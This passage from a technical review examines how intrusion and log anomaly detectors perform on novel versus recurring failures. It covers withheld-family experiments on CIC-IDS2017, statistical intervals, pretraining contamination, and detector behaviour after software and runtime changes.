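A test on another system changes many things at once. A case from another network doesn't necessarily have a new cause, since both datasets may contain the same type of attack. A detector trained on combined sources can also learn to tell the sources apart. When Arp and colleagues trained Drebin on benign apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app markets, its recall was 96.4%. When the malware came from Google Play too, recall was 84.6%. One of the five features that best identified benign apps in the mixed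 dataset was a Google Play web address, so the detector had partly learned where apps came from. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) recommends separating training and test data by source, so that a model isn't tested on the quirks of sources it has already seen.

### Are novel cases simply harder?

A detector might miss a novel failure because that type is hard to detect, whether or not the detector has seen it before. Some attacks do seem harder for a wide range of models. *Residual Observability and Attack Detectability in Encrypted OPC UA Traffic* (2026) tested four classifiers on encrypted industrial traffic and found that, at false-positive rates of about 5%, the order of detectability among attack families was the same for all four. If the novel group included an attack that was unusually hard to detect, the gap between performance on recurring and novel failures would widen for reasons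 unrelated to novelty.

A paired test can separate the two explanations. The evaluator scores the same cases twice, once with other examples of their type in the training data and once with the whole type withheld. Let *R*_inc be recall on the novel group when its types are included. The gap then splits into two parts:

*R*_rec − *R*_nov = (*R*_rec − *R*_inc) + (*R*_inc − *R*_nov).

The difference *R*_rec − *R*_inc reflects how hard the cases are, while *R*_inc − *R*_nov is the effect of novelty. Suppose a detector catches 95% of recurring failures (*R*_rec) and 22 of 40 novel ones, or 55% (*R*_nov). When training includes the types of those 40 failures, it catches 34 of them, or 85% (*R*_inc). Of the 40-point gap between recurring and novel failures, 10 points come from difficulty and 30 from novelty.

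Scoring the same cases twice also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose 21 of the 40 cases were caught both times, 13 only with the type included, 1 only with it withheld, and 5 neither time. Only the 14 cases whose result changed help show whether including the type matters. If it made no difference, and the cases were independent, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 1 would occur about 0.2% of the time.

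For a fair test, training data that includes the failure type must exclude the test case itself. The evaluator should reset both thresholds using the same normal data. Withholding a type also leaves fewer failures to learn from, so it helps to remove an equal number of other failures from the version that includes the type. The procedure takes much less computation with a retrieval system, because the evaluator can hide the relevant incidents from the archive without retraining anything.

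The test can't be run on a type that has occurred only once, because there is no other example to train on. The evaluator may also include examples that occurred after the test case. *R*_inc then explains the gap but doesn't estimate how well the system would have performed in service.

Zaro's experiment comes close to this design, since it scored the same six families with and without their examples in training. All four detectors caught at least 99.9% of attack flows when every family was included, so most of these attacks were detectable. Average recall fell considerably when a family was withheld. But the 99.9% is a total over all flows, and only 32 of the 14,642 attack flows in each test set were web attacks. The weakest detector missed about 13 flows on average. If they were all web attacks, it caught fewer than 60% of that family even with examples to learn from. Recall with and without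 training examples therefore has to be compared separately for each family.

### What can 20 novel incidents show?

Novel groups are often small. A common way to express the uncertainty is a 95% Wilson interval, which for a recall *p* measured on *n* independent cases is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

Catching 12 of 20 novel incidents gives a recall of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. A detector that caught none of the 20 could have a true recall of up to about 16%. Narrowing the interval to roughly 10 points either side of 60% would require about 90 novel incidents. At the Microsoft email service's rate of 163 novel incidents a year, collecting that many would take about seven months, and a smaller service might need years.

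A large number of records doesn't solve the problem if they all come from a few events, because thousands of flows from one new attack family are still one novel family. Suppose an evaluator withholds six families of 5,000 flows each, and the detector catches 95%, 90%, 80%, 40%, 10% and 5% of them. Average recall is about 53%. Treating the 30,000 flows as independent gives an interval of 52.8% to 53.9%. An interval calculated over the six family results, using the *t* distribution for small samples, runs from about 11% to 96%. Only the wider interval is useful for judging how the detector might perform on a seventh family. Zaro's intervals are calculated over five seeds, so they show how much results vary between runs on the same families but not how much they might vary with other attacks.

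For service failures, the incident is usually a better unit of measurement than the five-minute window. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues describe a common convention that gives a detector full credit for a run of anomalies if it detects any point in the run within a fairly small delay. The permitted delay has to be short. Without a limit, a detector that raises alarms at random in 1% of windows would have a 63% chance of getting credit for an incident that lasts 100 windows.

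### Pretraining data and the wording of labels

A language model's pretraining data may cover an incident that is missing from the archive the model searches. Companies publish accounts of their outages, so a model with pretraining data extending into 2026 may have been trained on Cloudflare's explanation of its November 2025 outage. When tested on that outage, the model may reproduce the published cause instead of inferring it from the telemetry. Such cases raise accuracy on incidents labeled novel and make the gap with recurring incidents look too small.

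Test cases may overlap with a model's pretraining data even after researchers remove duplicates from the data they control. Hadadi and colleagues' detector includes Mistral, a pretrained language model, which they trained further on logs. Their filter removes test sequences that also appear in their own training data, but it can't check for text that Mistral may have read earlier. The safest test cases are internal incidents that occurred after the model's pretraining data ended. The evaluator should also record the exact model version and switch off web search, which could retrieve the published explanation. Where only public incidents are available, the evaluator can give the model the company's name and the date, without any telemetry, and ask for the cause. The case is unsuitable if the model names the cause, but the model may have read about the incident even if it doesn't.

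Exact label matching, by contrast, exaggerates the gap between recurring and novel cases because it penalises mainly the novel ones. A system can copy an earlier label for a recurring incident, but for a novel one it has to invent a label, which may differ from the engineers' wording, as RCACopilot's "I/O Bottleneck" did.

People can judge whether two labels describe the same cause, but they need a rule written in advance. The rule might require the same faulty component and the same mechanism, so that an answer as vague as "configuration problem" would not pass. Graders should apply the same rule to recurring and novel cases, without knowing which is which. In Arp and colleagues' review of security papers, two people rated each paper independently, and a third helped resolve disagreements. Before the third person was involved, the ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832, where 1 is perfect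 agreement and values above 0.8 are considered reliable. An evaluation of diagnoses could use this procedure and report the same measure.

### A sample report

The service and all the numbers below are constructed. The system detects incidents and then uses a language model to suggest their causes.

| Setting | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule for a type | Same faulty component and same mechanism, chosen before training |
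| Training period | January to June |
| Test period | July to September, 200 incidents after removal of exact repeats |
| Exact repeats | 31 detected out of 31 |
| Updates | 1 August and 1 September, using the full history |
| Threshold | Set on normal data from June for a false-positive rate of 1% |
| False-positive rate in the test period | 1.3% |
| Possible pretraining contamination | None known: all incidents are internal and later than the model's pretraining data |

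The main results come from the middle one of five training runs. The paired test uses the 17 novel incidents whose type occurred more than once. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Result | Recurring | Novel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents and types | 180 incidents, 14 types | 20 incidents, 8 types | |
| Detected | 162 | 12 | |
| Recall over incidents | 90% (85–94%) | 60% (39–78%) | 30 points (11–52) |
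| Mean recall over types | 88% (81–95%) | 38% (0–75%) | 50 points |
| Detected by type | From 6 of 10 to 31 of 31 | Expired certificate 5 of 5; clock error 4 of 4; exhausted quota 2 of 3; oversized file 1 of 3; lock conflict 0 of 2; three single cases 0 of 3 | |
| Range over five training runs | 88–92% | 40–70% | |
| Paired test, 17 novel incidents | 15 detected with the type included | 12 detected with the type withheld | 18 points |
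| Correct cause, identical wording | 120 of 180 (67%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 57 points |
| Correct cause, judged by engineers | 126 of 180 (70%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 25 points |

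## How much detection is lost when an attack family is new?

Researchers report average losses in detection rate on new types of attack that range from almost nothing to more than 75 percentage points. The largest come from Zaro's preprint, in which four intrusion detectors caught nearly all attacks from known families but averaged only 23% to 76% on families withheld from training. Researchers who found smaller losses mostly used other datasets or a looser definition of a new attack.

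### Six withheld families

Zaro removed duplicate flows from the corrected CIC-IDS2017 dataset, along with addresses, port numbers and timestamps, which a detector could have used to recognise the attacking machines instead of the attacks. Each flow kept 82 numerical features, such as packet sizes and the time between packets. In each of five runs with different random seeds, the detectors trained on 80,000 benign flows and up to 15,000 flows from each attack family. Zaro used another 20,000 benign flows to set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%.

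The four detectors are a random forest, XGBoost and two neural networks. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The neural networks are a 1D-CNN, which detects patterns among neighbouring features, and an FT-Transformer, which learns how much weight to give each feature based on the others.

The six families are denial of service (DoS), which overloads a server; its distributed form (DDoS); port scans, which probe a machine for open services; brute-force password guessing; botnet traffic; and attacks on websites. When trained on all six, the detectors caught 99.9% to 100% of attack flows. The table shows the share of each family they caught after being retrained without that family.

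| Withheld family | Test flows | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| DDoS | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scan | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Brute force | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attack | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
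| Mean over families | | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |
| Mean over test flows | 14,642 | 85.1% | 70.0% | 37.0% | 37.1% |

All four detectors caught unseen DDoS traffic, probably because it resembles the DoS traffic that remained in training. But when DoS was withheld and DDoS remained in training, the neural networks caught only about 4% of DoS flows.

Port-scan results, like those for botnet traffic, varied widely between seeds. The random forest caught 81% to 85% of unseen port scans with two of the seeds and 23% to 26% with the other three. Whether it caught most port scans or missed most of them could therefore depend on which benign flows and known attacks were sampled for training. Zaro draws no conclusions about botnet traffic or web attacks because their rows are based on so few flows and vary so much between seeds.

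### Weighting and ranking

The random forest's 76.2% detection rate is an average that weights every family equally. Its average over test flows is higher, at 85.1%, because DoS and DDoS supply 10,000 of the 14,642 flows. The test set is capped at 5,000 flows per family, though, and in the full cleaned dataset DoS and DDoS make up about 95% of attack flows. Weighted by those sizes, the same detection rates would average about 97% for the random forest and 94% for XGBoost. XGBoost's average is thus 40%, 70% or 94%, depending on the weighting. The equal-weight average is the best guide to how a detector might handle the next new family, because it counts each family once, however many flows it has.

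AUROC can also make detection of new families look better than it is. The average AUROC over the withheld families was 0.963 for the random forest and 0.966 for XGBoost, although the random forest caught nearly twice as much at the chosen threshold. For unseen port scans, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 but caught only about 10% of them. On average, a port-scan flow outscored about 95% of benign flows, but it had to outscore 99% to raise an alarm. Lowering that requirement to 95% would have increased false alarms from about 400 to 2,000 among the 40,000 benign test flows.

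### Detectors designed for unknown attacks

Zaro tested two detectors trained only on benign traffic, so every attack family was new to them. An isolation forest scores a flow by how easily random splits of the data separate it from the rest, and an autoencoder scores it by how badly a neural network reproduces it after compressing it. At the same 1% target, the isolation forest caught an average of 10.5% of attack flows (AUROC 0.88) and the autoencoder 4.6% (AUROC 0.90). Benign traffic includes many odd flows, and an attack raises an alarm only if it looks stranger than almost all of them. The isolation forest did much better on port scans, catching 61.0% of them, more than any of the other detectors did when port scans were withheld.

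*A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2026) used another corrected version of the same recording and measured the false-positive rate needed to catch 95% of an attack class. For two withheld attacks, Heartbleed and SQL injection, the average rate was 18.5% for an autoencoder and 11.9% for the best of the seven detectors trained only on normal traffic. High detection rates for such systems mean little without the false-positive rate. *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues, 2021) makes this criticism of *Utilising Deep Learning Techniques for Effective Zero-Day Attack Detection* (2020), which reported accuracies of 75% to 98% for an autoencoder on CIC-IDS2017.

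Yet normal-only detectors can be far better on a particular attack. Wilkie and colleagues tested an ordinary neural network, trained on benign traffic and other attacks, on Heartbleed, which exploits a flaw in encryption software to read a server's memory. The network's AUROC was 0.07, so it usually rated Heartbleed as less suspicious than benign traffic. Their autoencoder, trained only on benign traffic, had an AUROC of 0.995. On SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input, the neural network did better, with an AUROC of 0.996 against the autoencoder's 0.686. The network's training data still included two other kinds of web attack. The Heartbleed results are uncertain because the recording contains very few Heartbleed flows. Zaro counted 11 and left the attack out.

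Zaro also tried a simple form of open-set detection, giving the random forest and XGBoost a separate class for each known attack family. The models raised an alarm when the most likely class was an attack or when confidence in "benign" was low. The random forest's mean detection of withheld families fell from 76.2% to 67.0%, while XGBoost's rose from 40.2% to 52.7%. Nearly all of XGBoost's gain came from the botnet family, which had only 221 test flows per run and where detection rose from 20.6% to 89.9%.

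### Slightly altered attacks

Examples of new attacks are scarce, so some researchers create substitutes by altering known ones. Zaro originally planned to do this and included withheld families only to check whether the altered attacks behaved like new ones, but they did not. The alterations were small and changed only features that an attacker can influence. Under the most effective alteration method, the random forest and XGBoost still caught 99.7% of attack flows, the FT-Transformer 94.6% and the 1D-CNN 90.9%. These rates are 24 to 72 percentage points above the detectors' mean rates for withheld families.

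A slightly altered attack stays close to examples the detector has learned, whereas a new family may have quite different features. Resistance to small changes therefore shows how stable a detector is around known attacks, but not whether it will recognise attacks that differ more. For the two tree-based detectors, an exact search of the permitted changes found almost none that would evade detection, so the high scores were not simply the result of weak alterations.

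Resistance to alterations also didn't reliably predict which detector would do best on new families. The random forest and XGBoost were equally resistant, but the random forest caught nearly twice as much of the withheld families. The FT-Transformer was more resistant than the 1D-CNN but slightly worse on new families. Across the four detectors, the rank correlation between resistance and performance on new families was 0.60, which could easily be chance with so few models (*p* = 0.21).

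These tests also help show whether the missed families were simply hard to detect, which the overall detection rate of nearly 100% for known attacks leaves open. When Zaro took the worst result for each of the six families under alteration and averaged them equally, the random forest still caught 99.5% and XGBoost 99.4%. Unaltered attacks were presumably at least as easy to catch, so these two detectors' losses on withheld families must come almost entirely from novelty. The 1D-CNN and the FT-Transformer averaged 84.7% and 88.4% under alteration, and even measured from those lower rates, they lost about 59 and 66 points, respectively, on withheld families.

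### Later traffic and a second recording

Zaro also withheld one family at a time in the time-ordered check, which tested three of the detectors on the latest 30% of each family's flows. Mean detection of withheld families was 69.6% for the random forest, 37.2% for XGBoost and 18.2% for the 1D-CNN. All three are lower than under the random split, even though there were more false alarms.

The same three detectors also went through the withheld-family test on a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three seeds. They again caught 99.9% to 100% of known attacks, and their mean detection of withheld families was 83.3%, 71.0% and 28.5%. XGBoost improved on its 2017 results mainly because its detection of unseen brute-force attacks rose from 4.2% to 100%, and of unseen botnet traffic from 20.6% to 99.9%. It still missed most port scans and web attacks. The 1D-CNN caught only 40.6% of unseen DDoS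 traffic, after catching all of it in the first dataset. How well a detector handles an unseen family on one network is therefore a poor guide to how well it will handle that family on another.

### Why did other tests find smaller losses?

Sarhan and colleagues also withheld one attack class at a time and found that, on average, detectors caught most attacks in the withheld class. They tested a random forest and a simple neural network, both types of model still in use, on UNSW-NB15, a laboratory dataset with nine attack classes. With each class weighted equally, the random forest detected an average of 80.7% of attacks in the withheld class and the neural network 85.5%. Both models caught about 99% or more of unseen backdoors, which give an attacker hidden access to a machine. The main exception was fuzzers, tools that send a program unusual input to find flaws in it. The random forest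 caught 14.8% of them and the neural network 20.1%, around 70 points lower than when fuzzers were included in training.

Weighting by class size changes the average here too, but in the opposite direction. The random forest caught only 59.1% of the "generic" class, which makes up two-thirds of the attack records. *A Comprehensive Study of Supervised Machine Learning Models for Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Lotfi and Lotfi, 2025) lists the dataset's class sizes, and weighting by them gives the random forest an average detection rate of about 65%.

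These detection rates are higher than Zaro's, and a looser threshold cannot explain the difference. Sarhan and colleagues report false-positive rates of about 0.1% to 0.6%, below the 1% target, and allowing more false alarms could only have raised detection. The threshold may partly explain the failure on fuzzers. With fuzzers withheld, the random forest's false-positive rate was only 0.06%, compared with about 0.36% when most other classes were withheld. At that higher rate, it would probably have caught more fuzzers.

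The data are a likelier explanation. Sarhan and colleagues repeated the test on the same captured traffic but with different features, based on NetFlow, a standard format for traffic records. The neural network's detection of unseen fuzzers rose 56 points, from 20.1% to 76.2%, while the random forest's detection of unseen exploits (attacks on known software flaws) fell 35 points, from 94.4% to 59.3%. In Zaro's experiments, changing only the dataset raised XGBoost's average by 31 points.

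The class boundaries may have contributed. UNSW-NB15 has more and narrower classes, so removing one leaves eight others, some of which may be similar to it. A worm, for instance, can spread by using an exploit. Sarhan and colleagues also used the complete dataset, and if it contained identical records under two attack names, a detector could have trained on copies of records from the class that was supposed to be new. Testing both sets of models on both datasets, with the same cleaning and threshold, could separate these explanations.

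Pooling known and new attacks can hide the loss altogether. Lotfi and Lotfi withheld the four rarest classes of UNSW-NB15 but report one recall figure for all attacks. Their best random forest had a recall of 94.4%, but only about 11% of the attacks in the test were new, so recall on those could be anywhere from roughly 48% to 100%. XGBoost, which they recommend for its speed, had an overall recall of 81.4% and could have missed every new attack. The false-positive rate they state for the random forest, 94.1%, cannot be right, because with so much benign traffic in the test it would have pushed precision far below the 86% they report.

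*A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System* (Hossain, Turja and colleagues, September 2026) claims almost no loss, with an accuracy of 99.28% on seen attacks and 99.07% on unseen ones in traffic from internet-connected devices. The paper describes holding back attack classes for testing, but its evaluation labelled a flow "zero-day" if the flow's distance score was at or above the 80th percentile. Such a flow can be an unusual example of a familiar attack. One set of about 10,000 supposedly rare anomalies consisted mostly of a common kind of flood. The three distance measures compared in the paper had AUROCs of about 0.5, no better than chance.

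The threshold was also looser, with a false-positive rate of 2.21% on unseen data. Hossain and colleagues also chose their model settings using a score that gave 60% of the weight to accuracy on the unseen data, so this data influenced the system before the final measurement. Their result is not good evidence against a loss on new families, because it does not measure recall on families absent from both training and tuning.

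### Attacks from other networks

Detectors usually lose much more when the whole network changes. In *Improving the Reliability of Network Intrusion Detection Systems through Dataset Integration* (2021), average accuracy was 0.905 when training and test data came from the same dataset and 0.533 when they came from different ones. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) found very weak transfer in both directions between UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT, a dataset from connected devices. The two datasets share only seven features, so the models also had less information than in the tests within one dataset.

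*The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) offers a cleaner comparison because it kept each detector's own benign traffic and brought in only the attacks from other networks, which left the false-positive rate unchanged. The detectors missed most of these attacks, but one caught botnet traffic with an F1 of 82% despite having no botnet examples in training. Another, trained on DDoS attacks, did very well on DoS attacks from other networks, even though those attacks worked differently. *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) replaced the benign traffic as well as the attacks, so its results combine missed attacks with false alarms on unfamiliar normal behaviour.

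*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026), a paper on networks of industrial devices, concludes from earlier studies that such failures recur in network intrusion detection. Those studies are strong evidence that a detector needs testing on the network where it will run, but weaker evidence about new attack families, because a detector can also miss a familiar attack when the network changes.

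### From withheld families to real attacks

Security researchers often call a withheld family a "zero-day" attack, but detection rates for withheld families are not estimates of detection rates for real zero-day attacks, which exploit vulnerabilities that defenders do not yet know about. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) reviewed documented incidents from 20 years and found that the vulnerabilities were new but the attackers' behaviour was not. A real zero-day attack may therefore produce traffic that resembles a known attack, in which case a withheld-family test would underestimate detection. It may also begin with a single request that looks ordinary, which could be harder to detect than a new kind of flood.

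Zaro's figures have further limits. They come from a single-author preprint, although the code and the results for each seed are public. The neural networks were fairly small and trained briefly, and larger ones might do better. The traffic comes from staged recordings, and most attack families in CIC-IDS2017 appear on only one of its five days.

The means are also uncertain because they cover only six families. An interval calculated over the six results in the table runs from about 51% to 100% for the random forest's mean and from 0% to 88% for XGBoost's. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a detector can be near-perfect on known attacks and still fail severely on new ones, but they do not show how much of a seventh family either detector would catch.

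## What happens to log anomaly detectors when the software changes?

After a software update, a log anomaly detector may raise false alarms about healthy behaviour it has never seen, or miss failures that look unfamiliar in the new logs. Detectors trained only on healthy logs mostly err by raising false alarms. In a test of eight such detectors, a change in the underlying cloud software cut average precision from 93% to about 55%, while average recall fell only from 95% to 91%. Classifiers trained on labelled failures usually raise fewer false alarms, but in some tests they missed many more failures after an update.

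### From log lines to an alarm

Most log detectors start with a parser, which reduces each line to a template by removing the parts that vary. For example, "Received block 38 from 12.2.1.6" becomes "Received block # from #". The detector then groups templates into sequences by time, by number of lines, or by session (all lines with the same identifier), and a model scores each sequence. DeepLog, a detector from 2017, learns the normal order of templates by predicting each one from those before it, and raises an alarm when the next template doesn't match its prediction. A classifier instead labels the whole sequence as normal or anomalous.

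Suppose a storage system writes three lines for every successful transfer:

1. Waiting for block # from #
2. Received block # from #
3. Verification succeeded for #

In the training logs, the second line followed the first 99% of the time, and a timeout message followed the first line the other 1%. An update then changes the second line to "Block # stored, sent by #". The system works as before, but the parser now produces a template that was never in the training data. DeepLog's model assigns that template zero probability of coming next, so DeepLog would flag every healthy transfer.

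LogAnomaly, a later detector, compares the wording of a new template with the known ones and substitutes the closest match, so it could recognise the rewritten line. But if the update also introduced the message "Received corrupt block # from #", LogAnomaly might match it to the old line for a successful transfer and treat a new type of failure as normal.

Log messages change often, although the usual figures are second-hand. Hadadi and colleagues, citing earlier work by Kabinna and colleagues, write that 25% to 40% of log statements change during their lifetime. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (Le and Zhang, 2022) cites a study of Microsoft's online services in which 30.3% of logs had changed in the latest version. The first figure covers a statement's whole lifetime and the second a single version, so their similarity is not evidence that either is correct. A more direct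 count comes from logs of Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets, where 104 of the 313 templates in version 3 do not occur in the logs of version 2.

### Random and chronological training data

Le and Zhang re-evaluated five deep-learning detectors, most with previously reported F1 scores above 0.9, on four public datasets: HDFS, from Hadoop's file system, and BGL, Spirit and Thunderbird, from three supercomputers. HDFS has no timestamps, so they compared random and chronological selection of training data only on the other three. Each time, they trained on about 80% of the data and grouped the logs into one-hour sequences. The table shows the BGL results, with random selection first and chronological selection second.

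| Detector | F1 | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | 0.927 → 0.426 | 1.0% → 56.3% | 90.3% → 98.8% |
| LogAnomaly | 0.931 → 0.483 | 0.8% → 44.9% | 90.3% → 79.8% |
| PLELog | 0.949 → 0.744 | 0.8% → 10.1% | 93.5% → 79.1% |
| LogRobust | 0.981 → 0.967 | 0.5% → 0.1% | 98.4% → 94.2% |
| CNN | 0.978 → 0.908 | 0.1% → 3.0% | 96.3% → 94.7% |

Random selection leaked information by letting the detectors train on messages that first appeared late in the recording. With chronological selection, DeepLog flagged about 456 of the 810 normal sequences but missed only about 2 of the 171 anomalous ones. These false alarms cut its F1 by more than half. LogAnomaly and PLELog also missed about a fifth of the anomalies. Le and Zhang did not separate new types of anomaly from familiar ones, so the cause of those misses is unclear.

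LogRobust and CNN were the most robust to software changes. Both were trained on labelled anomalies and represented each log template by the meaning of its words. The comparison does not show which of these two features helped more.

F1 can also be high despite many false alarms when anomalies are common. On Spirit, DeepLog scored 0.929 with random selection even though it flagged 61% of the normal sequences. Its precision and recall imply that about 80% of the test sequences were anomalous, compared with about 41% in the chronological test, where it scored 0.609. Part of the drop in F1 therefore comes from the lower share of anomalies. On Thunderbird, the chronological test had only 40 sequences, and DeepLog flagged all of them. When Le and Zhang reduced the share of anomalies in HDFS from 15% to 0.1%, DeepLog's recall dropped from 99.4% to 48.5%.

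The parser can make healthy logs look new even when the software has not changed. Drain, the default parser in Le and Zhang's study, often produced too many templates. Replacing it with IPLoM cut LogAnomaly's false-positive rate on BGL from 44.9% to 16.9% and raised its recall to 97.1%.

Later work mostly supports the warning about leakage. The lower scores that *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* reports under a time-ordered split came from a small, loosely structured industrial dataset. The problem could affect much of the field, because *A Comprehensive Study of Machine Learning Techniques for Log-Based Anomaly Detection* (2023) notes that researchers have mostly tested log detectors on public benchmarks, apart from some unreleased industrial data. Hadadi and colleagues cite later findings that many of these benchmarks don't require deep learning because simpler models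 are good enough, and that HDFS and BGL tests contain sequences that were already in the training data.

### Tests without repeated sequences

Putting the data in chronological order does not remove such repeats, because a healthy system writes the same sequences day after day. Hadadi and colleagues found that about a third of the test sequences had an exact copy in the training data for ADFA, a set of system calls (requests that programs make to the operating system) recorded on a Linux server under attack. The share was 50% for Spark, another data-processing system, 84% for Hadoop and up to 93% for HDFS. A detector that only memorised its training data could classify all of these copies correctly. Removing the copies from the Hadoop test set left about 5,300 of its 34,495 sequences.

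Hadadi and colleagues trained detectors on logs from Spark version 2 and tested them on logs from versions 2 and 3, with the repeats removed from the version 3 test.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexLog | 99.9% → 99.9% | 96.9% → 80.5% | 0.984 → 0.892 |
| LightAD | 99.9% → 98.1% | 93.9% → 70.8% | 0.968 → 0.829 |
| CNN | 99.9% → 99.2% | 87.8% → 73.6% | 0.935 → 0.840 |
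| LogRobust | 94.1% → 69.6% | 96.9% → 83.2% | 0.952 → 0.757 |
| DeepLog | 51.2% → 8.0% | 44.3% → 60.6% | 0.475 → 0.122 |

The first four are classifiers. Three of them kept almost perfect precision on the new version but missed many more failures, while LogRobust lost precision and also missed more failures. DeepLog, which was trained on the normal order of log messages, caught a larger share of failures than before, but 92% of its alerts were false alarms. The dataset was built by injecting 18 types of fault into the systems, so many of the missed failures were probably familiar faults that looked different in the new logs.

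Hadadi and colleagues give no scores for version 3 with the repeats left in, so the table doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the update and how much from removing the easiest cases. The test was also small. Of about 72 anomalous sequences, FlexLog caught about 58 and LightAD about 51.

Detectors can lose little performance even when many log messages are new. About 74% of the Hadoop 3 test sequences contained at least one unseen template, yet FlexLog's F1 fell only from 0.993 to 0.982 and LightAD's from 0.997 to 0.980.

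A more controlled test removed, repeated or reordered messages in a chosen share of HDFS sequences. When 30% of the sequences were altered, LogRobust's precision had dropped from 95.7% to 48.9%, but its recall only from 98.0% to 95.1%. Classifiers can therefore also raise false alarms on unfamiliar but healthy logs.

### Combining a language model with simpler models

FlexLog, Hadadi and colleagues' own detector, combines their log-trained version of Mistral with a decision tree, a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour model, which labels a sequence according to the most similar training examples. FlexLog raises an alarm only if more than half of these models classify the sequence as anomalous. Its training sets contained only 22% to 37% of the distinct labelled sequences that the other classifiers used.

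The combination did not always help. On Spark, Mistral alone had an F1 of 0.962, compared with 0.892 for FlexLog. Hadadi and colleagues blame the training data, which had too few anomalies to make the simpler models reliable. They had left the nearest-neighbour model out of this test, so the other two could outvote Mistral. On ADFA, FlexLog did better, with an F1 of 0.704 compared with 0.612 for Mistral alone. Replacing Mistral with GPT-4o made no significant difference. Both language models date from 2024, so these results may understate what current ones can do.

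Hadadi and colleagues also used ADFA to test detection of new attack types, withholding each of its six types from training in turn. FlexLog's recall was 89.4% when all types were in training and averaged 79.9% on withheld types. LightAD's fell from 81.4% to 66.0%, and LogRobust's from 70.8% to 40.2%. Because the training data had no examples of the withheld attack, removing repeats probably affected mainly normal sequences, so these losses are better evidence of missed novel attacks than the Spark results are.

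FlexLog's recall on individual attack types ranged from 65.0% to 91.3%. It was highest for password guessing against a file-transfer service, when the training data still included guessing with the same tool against another service. FlexLog's lead over LightAD is partly due to flagging sequences more readily. Based on their average precision and recall, FlexLog flagged roughly 8% of normal sequences and LightAD 4%. The difference between their F1 scores was not statistically significant.

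### Normality shift in cloud systems

In *CAShift*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when normal behaviour changes in cloud systems. They ran web applications on Kubernetes, which manages programs packaged in containers, and recorded system calls while automated browsers imitated ordinary users. The dataset has 27,000 recordings of normal behaviour, plus recordings of 20 attack scenarios, including escapes from a container into its host machine.

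The eight detectors learned from the publishing system WordPress 6.2, running on a standard container runtime (the software that starts and isolates containers). Yu and colleagues then changed the application, its version or the runtime. The table's means weight the detectors equally, and its last column shows the variational autoencoder (VAE), which had the best F1 before the changes. Like the autoencoders used in intrusion detection, the VAE scores data by how badly it reconstructs them.

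| Test data | Mean precision | Mean recall | VAE precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Application: Jinja2 | 72% | 93% | 87.7% |
| Application: Joomla | 65% | 96% | 86.7% |
| Version: WordPress 5.6 | 79% | 94% | 72.4% |
| Version: WordPress 4.8 | 70% | 91% | 89.1% |
| Runtime: gVisor | 56% | 91% | 50.2% |
| Runtime: cri-o | 55% | 91% | 52.3% |

Almost all of the average loss was in precision. The VAE detected more than 99.9% of attacks after every change, but under gVisor about half of its alarms were false. The ordinary autoencoder was the exception. Its recall fell from 89% to 68% under gVisor, so a change in healthy behaviour can sometimes also cause missed attacks.

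The runtime changes did so much damage because they altered healthy logs more than an attack does. The share of system calls with a particular name differed by at most 4.67 percentage points between attack and normal logs, but by more than 30 points between the old runtime and a new one. Changing several things at once made the problem worse. When a different application ran on cri-o, the VAE still caught 98.5% of attacks, but its precision was 42%.

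LogAD's F1 fell the most, from 0.956 to 0.620 under gVisor. The scores overstate how useful some detectors were. If attacks make up half of a test, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.667, about the same as the VAE's 0.668 under gVisor. Yu and colleagues also report scores from the best settings for each scenario, which an operator could not know in advance. The version tests went from a 2023 release to older ones from 2020 and 2017, so they show the effect of an unfamiliar version but not of an upgrade.

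None of the eight detectors in CAShift learned from labelled attacks. CAShift is therefore good evidence about false alarms after a normality shift, but it does not measure how differently detectors perform on recurring and novel attacks.

### How much did retraining recover?

Yu and colleagues tried continual learning, in which engineers label some logs from the changed system and train the detector further on them. Without the labels, the detector could learn to treat attacks in those logs as normal.

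Retraining the VAE recovered most of the lost F1. Under gVisor, its F1 rose from 0.668 to 0.940 after retraining on a random half of the new logs. Under cri-o, it rose from 0.687 to 0.937 after retraining on the half that the model had reconstructed worst. Across all six changes, its F1 averaged 0.833 without retraining and 0.953 after retraining on either a random 30% of the new logs or all of them.

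Retraining on too little new data could make a detector worse. When the VAE was retrained on only the worst-reconstructed 10% of the new logs, its average F1 fell to 0.725, below its score without retraining. With the same number of labels, selecting logs across a range of reconstruction errors gave an average F1 of 0.906. Yu and colleagues recommend selecting the worst-reconstructed logs, but for the VAE, random selection did better on average at 10%, 30% and 50% of the new logs.

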